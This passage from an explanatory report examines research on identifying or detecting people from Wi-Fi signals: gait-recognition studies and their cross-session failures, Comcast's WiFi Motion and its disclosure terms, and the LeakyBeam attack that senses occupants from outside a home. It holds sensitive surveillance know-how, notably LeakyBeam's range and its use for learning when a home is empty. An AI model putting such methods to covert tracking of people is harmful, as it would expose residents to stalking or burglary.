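Inviting people back on another day is a more direct test. In *MultiGait*, Todt, Dissert and colleagues (2026) recorded 199 people walking in November 2024 and asked all of them to return in February and March 2025. Sixty-four came back at least once. The researchers recorded each walk simultaneously with eight types of sensor, including video cameras, depth cameras, lidar (which measures distances with a laser) and Wi-Fi.

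For the single-session test, the researchers used one visit per person and divided its walks at random, much as in the BFId study. For the multi-session test, they trained the systems on the November and March recordings and tested them on those from February. The ranges below cover the four positions of each sensor:

| Sensor | Recognition system | Accuracy within one session | Accuracy on another session |
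|---|---|---|---|
| Video camera | GaitBase | 99.8–100% | 58.6–73.2% |
| Depth camera | GaitBase | 100% | 65.0–76.7% |
| Lidar | LidarGait | 99.7–100% | 74.3–78.4% |
| Wi-Fi (CSI) | LW-WiID | 97.9–99.6% | 0.1–2.1% |
| Wi-Fi (CSI) | BFId | 83.8–87.9% | 0.2–1.9% |
| Wi-Fi (BFI) | BFId | 97.2–99.3% | 0.7–1.2% |

Random guessing among 199 people would be right 0.5% of the time, so BFId kept almost none of its accuracy. The participants were still recognisable, since the best camera and lidar systems identified most of their walks. Some people had attended all three sessions, which gave the model recordings of them from two different months, but this did not restore its accuracy.

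Todt and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in how the Wi-Fi systems learn. Most of them, including BFId, learn to connect a recording directly with a person's label. They can use any difference between people's recordings to do this, including differences that come from the day of recording rather than the person's body. Most of the camera systems learn to compare recordings, which may make them better at picking out what stays the same. Small changes in the equipment may also have contributed, since BFId's models transferred poorly from one position to another.

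Two other tests in *MultiGait* support the same conclusion. When the researchers retrained BFId's network to tell four styles of walking apart, its accuracy on BFI was 65% to 82% for people in the training data and 34% to 39% for others. It had apparently learned what a style looked like for particular people. They also trained it to infer gender, and from BFI it was right 44% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that had learned to recognise height and build should have done better, because both differ on average between men and women.

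Despite these results, BFI may still be useful for recognising people over longer periods. Todt and colleagues say it is unclear whether the recognition systems are inadequate or the recorded traits are too unstable, and they expect the systems to improve. *Enabling Versatile Human Sensing through Wi-Fi Beamforming Feedback* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BeamLens, a system that used BFI to estimate the positions of a person's joints in three dimensions, with an average error of 8.64 centimetres. It also reconstructed silhouettes, and the area where a reconstructed silhouette overlapped the real one was 70.64% of the total area the two covered. BFI therefore contains some information about body shape, which a better model might use to identify people.

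But BeamLens needed a more elaborate setup than BFId. Zhang and colleagues used two routers, one with a horizontal row of antennas and one with a vertical row, and changed the antenna spacing to get a sharper picture. An outsider listening to a café's network could not make these changes. Zhang and colleagues also didn't test whether BeamLens could identify anyone.

The *MultiGait* results especially weaken the protest example, which requires a system to recognise someone on a different day. *BFId* defines the threat as linking recordings "from different points in time", but in its experiment those points were at most about an hour apart. It lists long-term robustness as an open question. As of late 2026, the published evidence shows that BFI can tell apart a large group of people within one visit, which might be enough to follow someone around a building for an afternoon, but not that an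 observer could recognise the same person the following week. The tests did not cover the days in between, so they don't show how quickly the accuracy declines.

*MultiGait* does not independently replicate the single-visit result. Both studies took place at KIT in November 2024 with about 200 people and the same models of router and Wi-Fi card, so their recordings probably overlap. In 2026, Todt and colleagues still described BFId as the only existing system that identifies people from BFI, which suggests that no other laboratory had published a comparable test.

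### Strangers, crowds and ordinary clothes

Todt and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the threat, because a more sophisticated model or better data preparation might identify people more accurately. That is a fair description of the model, but the test conditions favoured the observer because everyone followed the same path and the researchers controlled the room and the network traffic.

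The BFId paper acknowledges several limits. The model can only choose among enrolled people, so the experiment could not test how it would handle anyone else. The group was much larger than in most earlier studies, but small compared with the number of people who pass through a city centre or work for a large organisation. The clothing rules may have made identification easier, because loose clothes might hide a person's gait, or harder, because people who dress more differently from one another might be easier to tell apart. The participants' age range could also have affected the results. In *MultiGait*, Todt and colleagues note that their participants were mostly young and all able-bodied, and argue that such a uniform group may be harder to tell apart than the general population.

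Participants in the BFId study also walked one at a time. Custance, Khan and Parkinson (2026), in *Why Commodity WiFi Sensors Fail at Multi-Person Gait Identification*, tested what happens when several people move at once. Ten participants took part in scenarios where one, two or five people walked, and in another where one person walked while the others sat. The researchers recorded CSI with ESP32 chips, which are cheap and common in household devices, and tried six methods of separating the mixed signals. The methods' accuracy ranged from 39% to 56%. Because the methods differed only modestly, the researchers concluded that the measurements themselves were the main obstacle.

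Their chips recorded each subcarrier's strength but not its phase, so the figures don't apply directly to BFI. But BFI presents the same difficulty, because each beamforming report combines the effects of everyone near the link. BFI also arrives much less often, which would make it harder to separate people by the timing of their steps. Identifying people in a busy café would be far harder than in the Karlsruhe laboratory.

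### How the result was reported

The BFI result of nearly 100% accuracy covers only the 161 people with usable recordings, though press accounts usually apply it to all 197 participants, as Dumé did in November 2025. This error matters little in practice, since 161 is still a large group for such an experiment. It is much more misleading to leave out that the training and test walks came from the same visit.

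New Atlas' *Ordinary Wi-Fi can identify people with nearly 100% accuracy*, from August 2026, was more careful in one respect, explaining that the system needs reference recordings and can only identify people it already has on file. But it claimed that the method identifies people more reliably than a camera. In *MultiGait*, which appeared the following month, the best video system matched or beat BFId within a single session and was far more accurate across sessions.

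KIT contributed to the exaggeration. KIT (2025) advertised an audio programme about the research with a "100% success rate" and compared Wi-Fi devices to X-ray machines. Strufe said that the technique "works similar to a normal camera", with radio waves in place of light (CORDIS, *Big WiFi brother is watching you*). On 29 November 2026, more than two months after his colleagues had reported the drop to around 1%, the website SciTechDaily published a KIT text by Könemann (2026), *Even With Your Phone Turned Off, WiFi Can Still Identify You*, and the full headline still included a claim of almost perfect accuracy.

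## Argus and WhoFi: does identification survive strangers and new rooms?

BFId told 161 people apart, but only within a single visit. Its network has one output for each person, so adding another means training it again. *WhoFi* (Avola, Pannone and colleagues, July 2025), from Sapienza University in Rome, describes a more flexible design. Its network converts a Wi-Fi recording into a list of numbers called a signature, and a computer recognises people by comparing signatures. In principle this works for people the network has never encountered, but WhoFi's experiments did not include any. Argus, which a group at the University of California, Santa Cruz published in August 2026, keeps a fixed list of people. Its developers tested it on strangers and tested the same method in an unfamiliar room, and it had trouble in both tests.

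### From a recording to a signature

WhoFi's input is CSI from three receiving antennas with 114 subcarriers each, so every packet supplies 342 signal strengths. A transformer, the type of neural network also used in chatbots, processes a sequence of these packets. In a step called self-attention, it calculates how relevant every other packet in the recording is to each packet and averages their contents, weighted by relevance. Unlike BFId's LSTM, a transformer can compare the first and last packets directly. Self-attention ignores packet order, so WhoFi also adds a code for each packet's position.

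The transformer outputs a vector, a list with a fixed number of entries. One more layer converts it into the signature, which WhoFi scales to length one. The similarity of two signatures is their dot product, found by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. It ranges from 1 for identical signatures to −1 for signatures that point in opposite directions.

An untrained network produces signatures that say little about who is walking. Training changes this by showing it eight pairs of recordings at a time. Both recordings in a pair come from the same person, and the eight pairs come from eight different people. One recording in each pair serves as a query, with signature qᵢ, and the other as a gallery entry, with signature gᵢ. The network compares every query with every gallery entry, which gives 64 similarities. In symbols, the loss that Avola and colleagues describe is

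L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(qᵢ·gᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(qᵢ·gⱼ) ]

where N is the number of pairs. The fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the correct gallery entry, and training adjusts the network to make L smaller. Suppose all eight similarities for a query are equal. The fraction is then 1/8, and the query contributes 2.08 to the average. If the correct entry has a similarity of 0.9 and the other seven have 0.1, the contribution falls to 1.42. The loss therefore falls when a person's signatures move closer together and when they move away from everyone else's. The seven wrong entries are called in-batch negatives, because the batch itself supplies the counterexamples and nobody has to select them.

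### WhoFi's test on 14 people

To identify a person from a new walk, WhoFi calculates the walk's signature and ranks the stored signatures by their similarity to it. The right person came first in 95.5% of searches and in the top three in 98.1%. When an LSTM replaced the transformer, the right person came first in only 77.7%.

Rank-1 accuracy requires only one of a person's stored walks to rank first. Avola and colleagues also report mean average precision, which depends on how high all of the person's stored walks rank. It was 88.4%, so some of the right person's walks ranked below other people's.

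The recordings came from NTU-Fi, a public dataset from Nanyang Technological University. Fourteen people each took 60 short walks, some in a T-shirt, some with a coat over it, and some with a coat and a backpack. *A Survey on Wi-Fi Sensing Generalizability* (2025) lists two recording locations, a laboratory and a cubicle office. The dataset comes divided into 546 training walks and 294 test walks. *Resource-Efficient Wi-Fi CSI-Based Sensing via Exploiting the Age of Samples* (2026) describes it as a task with 14 classes, so the same 14 people appear in both parts.

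WhoFi's 95.5% was therefore measured on people already in the network's training data. Avola and colleagues do not report results for training the network in one of the two places and testing it in the other. They suggest that bones, organs and body composition affect the signal, but the experiment could not separate their effects from those of build, clothing or gait.

The design still matters because signatures free an operator from the fixed list of people that a classifier requires. The operator can enrol a stranger by storing a single vector, and can link two recordings of the same stranger without knowing who it is. The operator can also set a minimum similarity and treat anyone below it as unknown. Whether the stored vector is legally a biometric identifier depends on statutes such as the one in Illinois.

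3D-ID and XModal-ID were tested on people absent from their training data, and the results provide some evidence that comparison works for strangers. WhoFi has not yet reported a comparable test.

### Identifying people who stand still

Everyone in the WhoFi, BFId and XModal-ID experiments walked. A system that recognised people while they sat or stood could also cover waiting rooms, offices and bedrooms. Another Sapienza group, with some of the same members, tested standing people in *Transformer-Based Person Identification via Wi-Fi CSI Amplitude and Phase Perturbations* (Avola, Bernardini and colleagues, 2025). Each of six people stood midway between two ESP32 chips placed three metres apart and faced six directions in turn, for two and a half minutes each. The group's transformer reached 99.82% accuracy. A much simpler network, which averaged each one-second window and so discarded all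 movement within it, still reached 94.36%.

The high score partly reflects how the researchers divided the data. They trained the model on the first 70% of each recording and tested it on the last 20%, so the test covered the final half-minute of a pose already in the training data. Someone who stood slightly to the left during training probably still stood there during the test. The room also stayed the same.

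Dividing recordings into overlapping windows can cause an even more serious problem. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) gives the overlap between neighbouring windows as (L − s)/L, where L is the window length and s is the step from one window to the next. With 700 measurements per window and a step of one, neighbours share 99.86% of their contents, so a random split puts near-copies of most test windows in the training data. The Sapienza researchers avoided this by splitting each recording before cutting it into windows, but the two parts still came from the same pose.

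*ARGUS* (Bhatia, Kocheta and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter split and a much larger group. Its 154 participants come from *EHealth CSI* (2023), a dataset that also contains smartwatch heart rates, which its creators share with other researchers on request. This reuse shows that CSI recordings collected for another purpose can be used to identify people years later, if the recordings are labelled by person.

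Each participant spent a minute in each of 17 positions or activities, 14 of them static, in a three-by-four-metre room. A router and a laptop stood on opposite sides of the person, and a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, recorded the CSI with one antenna. All three devices were about one metre from the person. Bhatia and colleagues kept each recording whole and used 11 of each person's for training, three for tuning and three for the final test. Argus therefore had to recognise people in positions or activities that were not in their training or tuning recordings.

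Argus condenses six seconds of CSI, about 50 measurements, into a table of statistics. For each of 64 frequency bands, it takes the signal strength, the phase and the changes in phase, and calculates values such as the average, the spread and how much of the fluctuation is slow or fast. A small transformer uses the table to score each of the 154 people. For longer recordings, Argus averages the scores from overlapping six-second windows, up to 19 of them in a minute.

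| Length of recording | Argus: right person first | Argus: in the top three | Argus: in the top five | Earlier transformer on raw CSI: right person first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 78.88% | 95.42% | 96.80% | 82.37% |
| 18 seconds | 82.64% | 97.79% | 98.66% | 78.04% |
| 60 seconds | 84.85% | 98.61% | 99.26% | 77.10% |

Random guessing would put the right person first in 0.6% of cases and in the top five in about 3%. With a full minute, Argus picked the wrong person for about 70 of the 462 test recordings but left the right person out of the top five for only about three.

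Signal strength carried nearly all the useful information. Argus was as accurate with signal strength alone as with all three kinds of measurement, while phase alone gave 41.47% accuracy and changes in phase only 3%. This makes sense for people who hardly move, because their bodies block and reflect the signal steadily, so the average over a few seconds contains most of what there is to measure. The result also suggests that the positions of the devices matter a great deal, since at one metre, with the person directly between the router and the laptop, the body affects a large share of the signal. Bhatia and colleagues did not test the distances a café's router would have to cover.

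### Thirty-one strangers

Argus always matches a person to someone enrolled, because it divides a total probability of 100% among the enrolled people. It can detect a stranger only indirectly, when the probability is spread so thinly that even the best match scores low. Bhatia and colleagues tested this by leaving 31 of the 154 participants out of the training and treating them as strangers. Argus identified the remaining 123 people with 78.69% accuracy.

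They measured the rejection of strangers by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of enrolled people a system accepts against the share of strangers it accepts, for every possible threshold. The AUROC is the probability that the system is more confident about a randomly chosen recording of an enrolled person than about a randomly chosen recording of a stranger. A value of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect.

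Argus scored 0.744 at distinguishing enrolled people from strangers when confidence was the highest probability, and 0.754 when it was based on how concentrated the probabilities were. This means that if you pair a stranger with an enrolled person, the stranger gets the higher confidence score about a quarter of the time.

How well this would work at a door or on a street depends on the threshold. If the confidence scores of enrolled people and strangers followed bell curves of the same width, then with an AUROC of 0.75, a threshold that accepts 80% of enrolled people would also accept about 46% of strangers. A threshold that accepts only 1% of strangers would accept fewer than 9% of enrolled people. These are rough estimates, since the real curves may have other shapes, but Bhatia and colleagues also conclude that Argus is not good enough to control access by itself.

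A classifier's confidence is a makeshift way of detecting strangers. WhoFi's training method might do better, since it teaches a network to measure how alike two recordings are. Bhatia and colleagues themselves recommend adding a loss of this type. But the WhoFi experiment included no strangers, so it didn't test whether the method detects them better.

### Errors that fall on the next participant

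When Argus misidentified a six-second window, its answer was the participant numbered one higher or lower 61.9% of the time. If its mistakes were unrelated to the numbering, this would have happened about 1.3% of the time.

Something in the recordings, not the numbers themselves, made people with neighbouring numbers look alike. When Bhatia and colleagues gave the participants new random numbers and retrained Argus, its mistakes no longer clustered around neighbours under the new numbers, but they did when the researchers converted the answers back to the original numbers.

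The most likely explanation is that the numbers follow the order of recording. Two people who visited the laboratory one after the other would have had the same temperature, router placement and chair positions. Small changes would then have built up over the weeks. Bhatia and colleagues also mention the structure of the sessions and similarities between participants, which could arise if friends or relatives came together.

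If recording order is the cause, Argus, like BFId, may have identified many people from the conditions of each visit. The pattern in the table fits this explanation. A model that could estimate roughly when a recording was made would often confuse a person with the one recorded just before or after, but would almost always have the right person in its top three. This is not proof, and bodies surely contributed something, but it makes 84.85% an uncertain measure of how well Argus recognises a body.

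*EHealth CSI* also includes recordings of the empty room. Todt and colleagues used such recordings to check whether BFId had learned the state of the room, and the same check would be possible here. Bringing the participants back in a different order would be a better test.

### Two rooms for training, a third for testing

To test identification in new rooms, Bhatia and colleagues used WiMANS, a public dataset of six people in a classroom, a meeting room and an empty room. It contains 11,286 three-second recordings. According to *From User Recognition to Activity Counting* (2026), about 5% of them show nobody, 32% show one person and the rest show two to five people at once, who may be walking, waving, lying down or doing nothing.

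Argus decides whether each of six people is present, rather than picking one person out of 154, and a recording counts as correct only if all six decisions are right. When the training and test recordings came from the same room, Argus was correct for 95.07% of recordings on average. When it was trained on two rooms and tested in the third, that fell to between 14% and 28%.

The scoring rule makes the drop look somewhat worse than it is, because all six decisions must be right. If the decisions were independent and equally likely to be right, scores of 14% to 28% would mean that about 72% to 81% of individual decisions were right. That is still weak, because a system that always answered "absent" would get about 58% of them right.

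Recordings from the new room helped quickly:

- With 15 recordings from the new room, or 45 seconds in total, a model trained on these and the two other rooms scored 31% to 36%. A model trained on the 15 recordings alone scored 14% to 18%.
- With 376 recordings, a quarter of the training data for that room and about 19 minutes in total, the combined model scored 82% to 93%.

Data from two other rooms thus helped about as much as 45 seconds of data from the room where the model was tested. Training in other rooms helps, but most of what a model has to learn is specific to the room.

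The extra recordings are labelled, so an operator has to know which of the six people were in the room during those 19 minutes. An employer could get labels for a new meeting room by asking staff to take part. Police who had recorded a suspect in one café could not label recordings from another unless they already knew when the suspect was there, which is what they wanted the system to find out. The suspect's phone might supply some of the labels, as in the scenario that Todt and colleagues describe.

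An independent experiment produced a similar result with walking people. In *XGait*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded 27 members of their laboratory in Xi'an, simultaneously using Wi-Fi and an inaudible 19 kHz tone from a loudspeaker. Ten of them walked in a laboratory, a home and a meeting room. In a room the model had not trained in, its accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing, but it recovered sharply once the researchers added 2% of the new room's data.

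The system was less accurate even on a new route through the same home. It came close to its maximum accuracy when the researchers split the home recordings at random. When they instead trained it on three paths, tuned it on a fourth and tested it on a fifth, Wi-Fi alone identified the right person among 19 in 38.9% of cases, compared with 64.01% for sound and 68.75% for the two together. Sound waves at 19 kHz are less than two centimetres long, about a third of the length of the Wi-Fi waves, so they show limb movement in finer detail.

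### Other days and other clothes

Bhatia and colleagues ask for future tests across days, rooms, devices and recording orders. *A CSI Dataset for Wireless Human Sensing on 80 MHz Wi-Fi Channels* says that most public datasets have little or no such variety, and offers recordings of 13 people in different environments, on different days and with different hardware. *A Multi-Day, Multi-Floor, Multi-Environment 2.4 GHz Wi-Fi CSI Dataset* (2024) covers two days, but it was designed for studying indoor positioning rather than identifying people.

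XGait includes a small test of identification across days. Six participants came to the meeting room on several days within one week, in whatever they were wearing. Xu and colleagues first applied a model that had not trained on these recordings and found that it stayed reasonably accurate, though Wi-Fi was much less accurate than sound.

This is more encouraging than *MultiGait*, in which Wi-Fi systems recognised at most about 2% of walks from another month. The two results may well be compatible, because guessing among six candidates is right one time in six, and a room changes less in a week than in three months. Xu and colleagues attribute Wi-Fi's weakness to clothing, because fabrics absorb and scatter radio waves differently. Their experiment can't confirm this, since the clothes and the days changed together. WhoFi's walkers also changed clothes, and the network still recognised them,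 but it had trained on walks by the same people. Nobody has yet shown how well Wi-Fi can identify people in a large group after a few days.

### Who bears the errors

An average accuracy can also hide differences between people. In XGait's home test on a new path, Wi-Fi correctly identified only seven of the 19 participants more than half the time. It mistook several of the others for the same two people, users 1 and 8. If user 8 were on a watch list, some innocent people would set off the alarm, probably repeatedly.

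Braga and colleagues, whose systematisation of Wi-Fi biometrics appeared in November 2025, argue that the field's usual evaluation methods conceal such problems. Of the 16 systems they examined, ten lacked error rates and 14 lacked an AUROC. The comparison is a little harsh, because six of the systems recognise gestures, estimate poses, count people or do other work in which nobody has to be accepted or rejected. Still, five of the ten that do recognise people lack the error rates.

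In their own experiment with hands held above an antenna, they measured how unevenly errors fell on the 20 participants with the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality. It is 0% if everyone has the same error rate and approaches 100% if one person accounts for all the errors. A neural network had a lower equal error rate than a random forest, which combines many decision trees (0.14% against 0.28%), but a higher Gini coefficient (48% against 40%). The random forest also worked with a moderate threshold for 18 of the 20 people, whereas the neural network needed extreme thresholds for most of them.

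Rare errors will fall unevenly among 20 people, so some of this difference may be chance. The difference in thresholds is stronger evidence, and it matters on a street, where a system normally uses one threshold for everyone.

### One target among 1,000 passers-by

Most people who walk past a surveillance system are not its target, so even low error rates are a problem. In an invented example, 1,000 people pass a café in a day and one of them is the target. The system detects the target 80% of the time and wrongly identifies 1% of everyone else as the target.

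On an average day, 1% of the other 999 people trigger an alarm, or about ten false alarms. The target has an 80% chance of triggering one. Over many days there would be about 12 false alarms for every true match, so an officer who responded to an alarm would find the right person about 7% of the time. If the target came past only one day in ten, there would be about 125 false alarms for every true match.

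The example also assumes better performance than current technology achieves. Under the same bell-curve assumption, detecting 80% of targets at a false acceptance rate of 1% would require an AUROC of about 0.99. At an AUROC of 0.75, a system that detected 80% of targets would also flag about 450 of the 999 others.

An operator could wait for a second match before acting. If errors were independent, about one of the 999 would trigger two false alarms in a row every ten days, while the chance of detecting the target twice would still be 64%. But errors are not independent if the system keeps confusing the same people, as it did in XGait, so someone falsely matched once may well be falsely matched again.

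### What a shortlist is good for

Bhatia and colleagues present Argus as a way to shortlist likely identities for a second check. Its top match is wrong 15% of the time, but that matters little for this purpose. Among its enrolled participants, Argus narrowed 154 candidates to five and almost always kept the right one.

Surveillance rarely depends on one source. An investigator with five possible names could check camera footage, door records or the location of the candidates' phones. If the system raised ten alarms a day, police couldn't make an arrest on each one, but an officer could compare ten faces with a photograph in a few minutes. The radio system would then save work by narrowing down the footage to check. A weak radio match can also strengthen other weak evidence. If a suspect usually arrives at nine and is one of five candidates for a person who comes through the door at nine,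 the match and the timing may be convincing together even though neither is convincing alone.

This method is best suited to closed places, such as an office where everyone is on the staff list. Strangers are uncommon there, the employer can record labelled data in each room, and the system can collect new recordings as conditions change. A landlord or a prison could do the same. People in these places may also find it hard to refuse. Bhatia and colleagues call for informed consent, visible ways to opt out and limits on how long operators keep identity data, and say that nobody should use a system such as Argus to check identities covertly.

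The shortlist is much less useful on a street. If a passer-by has never been enrolled, the system still returns five names, all wrong, and the second check has to rule out five people who were not there. An investigator who expects the list to contain the right person may instead settle on whichever of the five fits best.

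## Comcast's WiFi Motion: movement detection sold to households

The identification systems described so far ran in experiments. Comcast, an American internet provider that sells its service as Xfinity, offers its customers a simpler kind of Wi-Fi sensing. The feature, WiFi Motion, uses a home router to detect movement and sends alerts to the customer's phone. Comcast does not sell it as a way to identify anyone. But a timed record of movement in a home can reveal a lot about the people who live there, and in some homes only one person could have made the movements.

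### What the router detects

WiFi Motion monitors the radio links between the router, which Comcast calls a gateway, and up to three other devices, such as a television or a printer. The devices have to stay in one place and switched on, so Comcast excludes phones, tablets, computers and wearables. The company tells customers to picture an oval connecting the gateway to each device. Movement counts as an event only if it occurs inside an oval, where it disturbs the signal.

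The alert names the device that sensed the movement but gives no exact location. Since customers know where their devices are, such as a printer, this often tells them which part of the home someone is in. The app sends one notification when movement begins, then waits until two minutes after the movement stops before sending another. Customers can also watch a live view and scroll through the past seven days of events.

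The system has three sensitivity settings. The highest may detect the wave of a hand, the medium detects someone walking through a room, and the lowest detects larger movements such as dancing. Xfinity suggests the lower settings for people who share walls with neighbours.

Customers can also filter out pets weighing up to about 40 pounds (18 kilograms). The pet's movements are then left out of the notifications and the event history, but they still appear in the live view. The filter roughly estimates a body's size from how strongly its movement disturbs the signal, so it may also hide a small child. WiFi Motion does not otherwise distinguish one body from another.

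### How many homes have it

WiFi Motion is off by default. To turn it on, a customer opens the Xfinity app, ticks a box to accept Comcast's service agreement and privacy policy, and chooses the devices. The Circuit, a trade publication for security professionals, traces the feature to a company email that a customer posted in August 2024. In an earlier version of its support page, Comcast described it as an early-access preview for two gateway models. On 18 August 2026, Comcast made it part of Xfinity Shield, a bundle that also includes network security and parental controls. By then, 9to5Mac listed six compatible models.

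In its announcement, Comcast (2026) promised protection for "tens of millions of homes and devices", a figure that covers the whole bundle and counts devices as well as homes. Headlines such as The Next Web's *Comcast is turning tens of millions of routers into motion detectors* (2026) applied the figure to WiFi Motion alone. Gizmodo used a more cautious figure in its headline, *Millions of Comcast WiFi Routers Can Now Tell When You’re Moving Around*. Millions of households can probably turn the feature on, but Comcast did not say in its announcement how many have.

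In Canada, Rogers offers a feature with the same name through its own Xfinity app. It too is off by default and keeps seven days of activity history for the customer to review.

### What Comcast stores and may disclose

Customers can see seven days of history, but what Comcast keeps may differ. The Circuit found that Comcast's documentation does not specify what information the company retains, for how long, or what it would hand over in response to a legal demand. According to TidBITS's *Comcast Turns Wi-Fi Gateways into Motion Detectors*, Comcast stores the events in its cloud systems. Comcast says it does not monitor the motion or the notifications. Both can be true, because Comcast could store the records without reading them until someone requests them.

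Comcast's terms allow it to disclose information from WiFi Motion to third parties "without further notice to you" in three situations: a law enforcement investigation or proceeding, a dispute to which Comcast is a party, and a court order or subpoena. Because the terms list court orders separately, they appear to let Comcast help an investigation voluntarily. The clause applies "subject to applicable law", so it does not settle whether American police need a warrant for such records. The terms also appear to let Comcast use the record of movement in a customer's home as evidence if that customer sued the company.

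Boing Boing (2025) drew attention to the clause in June 2025, writing that Comcast would tell the police or any other third party about customers' movements. This was an exaggeration, since the clause allows Comcast to disclose the information only in the three situations and does not say that it will. Comcast does not appear to have replied publicly at the time. When it launched Xfinity Shield in 2026, its executives stressed that customers must opt in and that the feature does not record video, take photos or identify people, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Comcast also said it does not track individuals or their precise movements. The Next Web reported that Comcast did not respond to questions from the technology site CNET.

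These assurances address the fear that Comcast is watching or recognising people, but not the criticism about disclosure. The clause was still in the terms after the launch. The security expert Bruce Schneier quoted it in September and said the feature "sounds like a great surveillance tool" (Schneier (2026), in *Wireless Routers as Motion Detectors*).

### What a record of movement reveals

A woman who lives alone might use WiFi Motion with a thermostat by the front door, a television and a speaker in the bedroom. On Monday, the thermostat's link registers movement at 8:10, and no link registers any more until the thermostat's does at 18:40. She was probably out for ten and a half hours. That night, the television's link registers movement until 23:15 and the speaker's does at 23:20, then none do until 6:50, so she probably slept for about seven and a half hours. The last device to register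 movement before a gap suggests whether she was out or asleep.

A week of such records shows her routine, and departures from it may be more revealing. Movement at three every morning could mean illness or insomnia. If the thermostat and the speaker register movement in different parts of the home at the same moment, she may have a visitor. None of this requires the system to recognise her, because the account has her name and address and she lives alone.

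In larger households, knowing people's schedules can reveal who moved. Xfinity advertises WiFi Motion as a way to know "if your kids got home from school on time". The alert only shows that something moved near the door, but a parent who expects a child at half past three knows who it was. A cleaner who comes every Tuesday at ten is just as easy to recognise.

The router also records which phones are connected, and Comcast's parental controls let families create profiles that group devices by person. If the phones of three people in a family of four have left the network, movement in the home probably comes from the fourth person. Comcast does not say that it combines the movement and connection records, but anyone who obtained both could.

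Xfinity also asks customers to choose Away mode when they expect no movement at home. Comcast has since added Dark Watch, a mode they can schedule for sleeping hours. If Comcast stores these settings, they reveal a household's routine more directly than the motion events do.

The record is better evidence that someone was home than that the home was empty. A person outside the ovals produces no events, and neither does someone who keeps still. A large dog can also trigger the system, so an event doesn't prove that a person was there. A TidBITS reader who tested WiFi Motion decided against using it because an alert during a holiday would cause worry without showing whether anything was wrong.

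### People who did not agree

Only the account holder ticks the box. Partners, children, guests and employees such as cleaners, nannies and carers also appear in the record, but no set-up step involves telling them or asking for their agreement. Comcast makes the customer "solely responsible" for complying with any applicable laws. In the EU, a householder's duties towards these people would depend partly on whether data protection law's exemption for household activities applies.

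The account holder can also use the feature to monitor other people in the home. Someone at work could check when their partner got up or whether the nanny stayed near the baby's room. Home mode does not send notifications by default, but the events still appear in the app. Comcast warns that movement on the other side of a shared wall can trigger alerts, so the feature may detect neighbours too.

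WiFi Motion collects much less than a camera. CNET's Tyler Lacoma, whose argument The Next Web summarises, considers presence sensing the opposite of invasive surveillance for this reason. His argument is strong for someone choosing between the two for their own home but weaker for guests. A guest can notice a camera and ask about it but has no reason to suspect a thermostat. A household might also put a motion-sensing device in a bedroom where nobody would accept a camera.

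### LeakyBeam: detecting occupants from outside

Leaving WiFi Motion off does not stop an outsider from detecting people through the home's Wi-Fi. LeakyBeam, an attack by Xiao and colleagues, uses beamforming feedback information (BFI), which devices send to improve the connection even if no one in the home uses sensing.

LeakyBeam checks for movement and breathing. Movement makes the signal strengths in the reports vary more than usual. When someone sits still, their breathing changes the phase in a regular rhythm, whereas an empty home produces only scattered noise. Unlike most of the identification systems, LeakyBeam doesn't need labelled recordings from the home, because it only has to detect a change.

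Xiao and colleagues tested eight routers at three sites, with the connected device in three positions at each. For every combination of router, site and position, they made 54 recordings of 30 seconds: 18 with nobody there, 18 with someone moving and 18 with someone still. Eight volunteers acted as the occupants.

Using movement alone, LeakyBeam detected 57.9% of the occupied cases, with a false alarm rate of 0.3%. Adding breathing detection raised these figures to 82.7% and 3.3%. Most of the people it then missed must have been keeping still. If it detected everyone who moved, it detected only about 65% of those who kept still.

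In a separate test with one router, accuracy averaged over occupied and empty cases was still about 88% with the receiver 20 metres from the home. It dropped sharply at 25 metres, where the receiver no longer picked up the reports. A comparison system that used CSI performed close to chance even at five metres, because the wall had weakened the signal it relied on.

Detection also depends on the occupant's distance from the connected device. LeakyBeam could detect someone walking as far as seven metres away, and detected a person seated four metres away in 86.7% of cases. A large house with a single device could therefore have blind spots. The test covered walking, stretching, standing and sitting, so it does not show how well the method detects people asleep in bed. Robot vacuum cleaners could also cause false alarms.

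Xiao and colleagues are concerned about burglars, who would mainly want to know that a home is empty. If a home is empty half the time and the average error rates apply, LeakyBeam would be right about 85% of the time when it reported the home empty. If someone is home 80% of the time, that figure falls to about 58%. In that case, a burglar who relied on one half-minute recording would often meet an occupant, though longer observation could reduce the risk.

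The researchers also tried to follow a person from room to room. In a two-storey building of about 600 square metres, they put one device in each of five rooms and traced a person's route from outside for ten minutes by checking which device showed the strongest signs of activity. An observer would have to know which room each device was in. The test covered only one walk in one building, so it shows that tracking is possible but not how reliable it is.

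Comcast and an outsider would learn different things about the same home:

| | Comcast, through WiFi Motion | An outsider, through LeakyBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | A compatible gateway and a customer who opts in | A receiver within about 20 metres and a connected device that sends BFI |
| Information | Which of up to three devices sensed movement, and when | Whether anyone is there, including many people who are still |
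| History | Seven days in the app; Comcast's own retention period is unclear | Whatever the outsider records while in range |
| Link to a person | The customer's name and address | The address, and whatever the outsider knows about the residents |
| Effect of turning WiFi Motion off | Detection stops | None |

An outsider who watches a home for a week could reconstruct much of the same routine, but would have to stay nearby or leave equipment there. Comcast can collect records from a very large number of homes without sending anyone. Police or a party in a lawsuit can also ask Comcast for records of past weeks, if it still has them. Past BFI is available only if someone recorded it at the time.

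### What it would take to identify people

TidBITS argues that WiFi Motion's inability to identify people is a choice rather than a limit of the technology, and cites the Karlsruhe result of 99.5%. This is partly right, because the gateway already measures how bodies affect radio signals. But a list of times and device names doesn't show how someone walks or is built. To identify people, Comcast would need detailed recordings of known people and a model trained on them, as Todt and colleagues did.

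The gateway would first have to keep the raw measurements, or at least a summary of them. In the earlier 160 MHz example, one device sends a three-kilobyte report ten times a second, so its BFI would take up about 2.6 gigabytes a day. The gateway could save most of that space by recording only when someone moves, or by reducing each walk to a short signature, as WhoFi does. Comcast does not publish enough about its storage to show whether it keeps anything of this kind. The detection software reportedly comes from another company, Cognitive Systems, so Comcast may not have designed this part.

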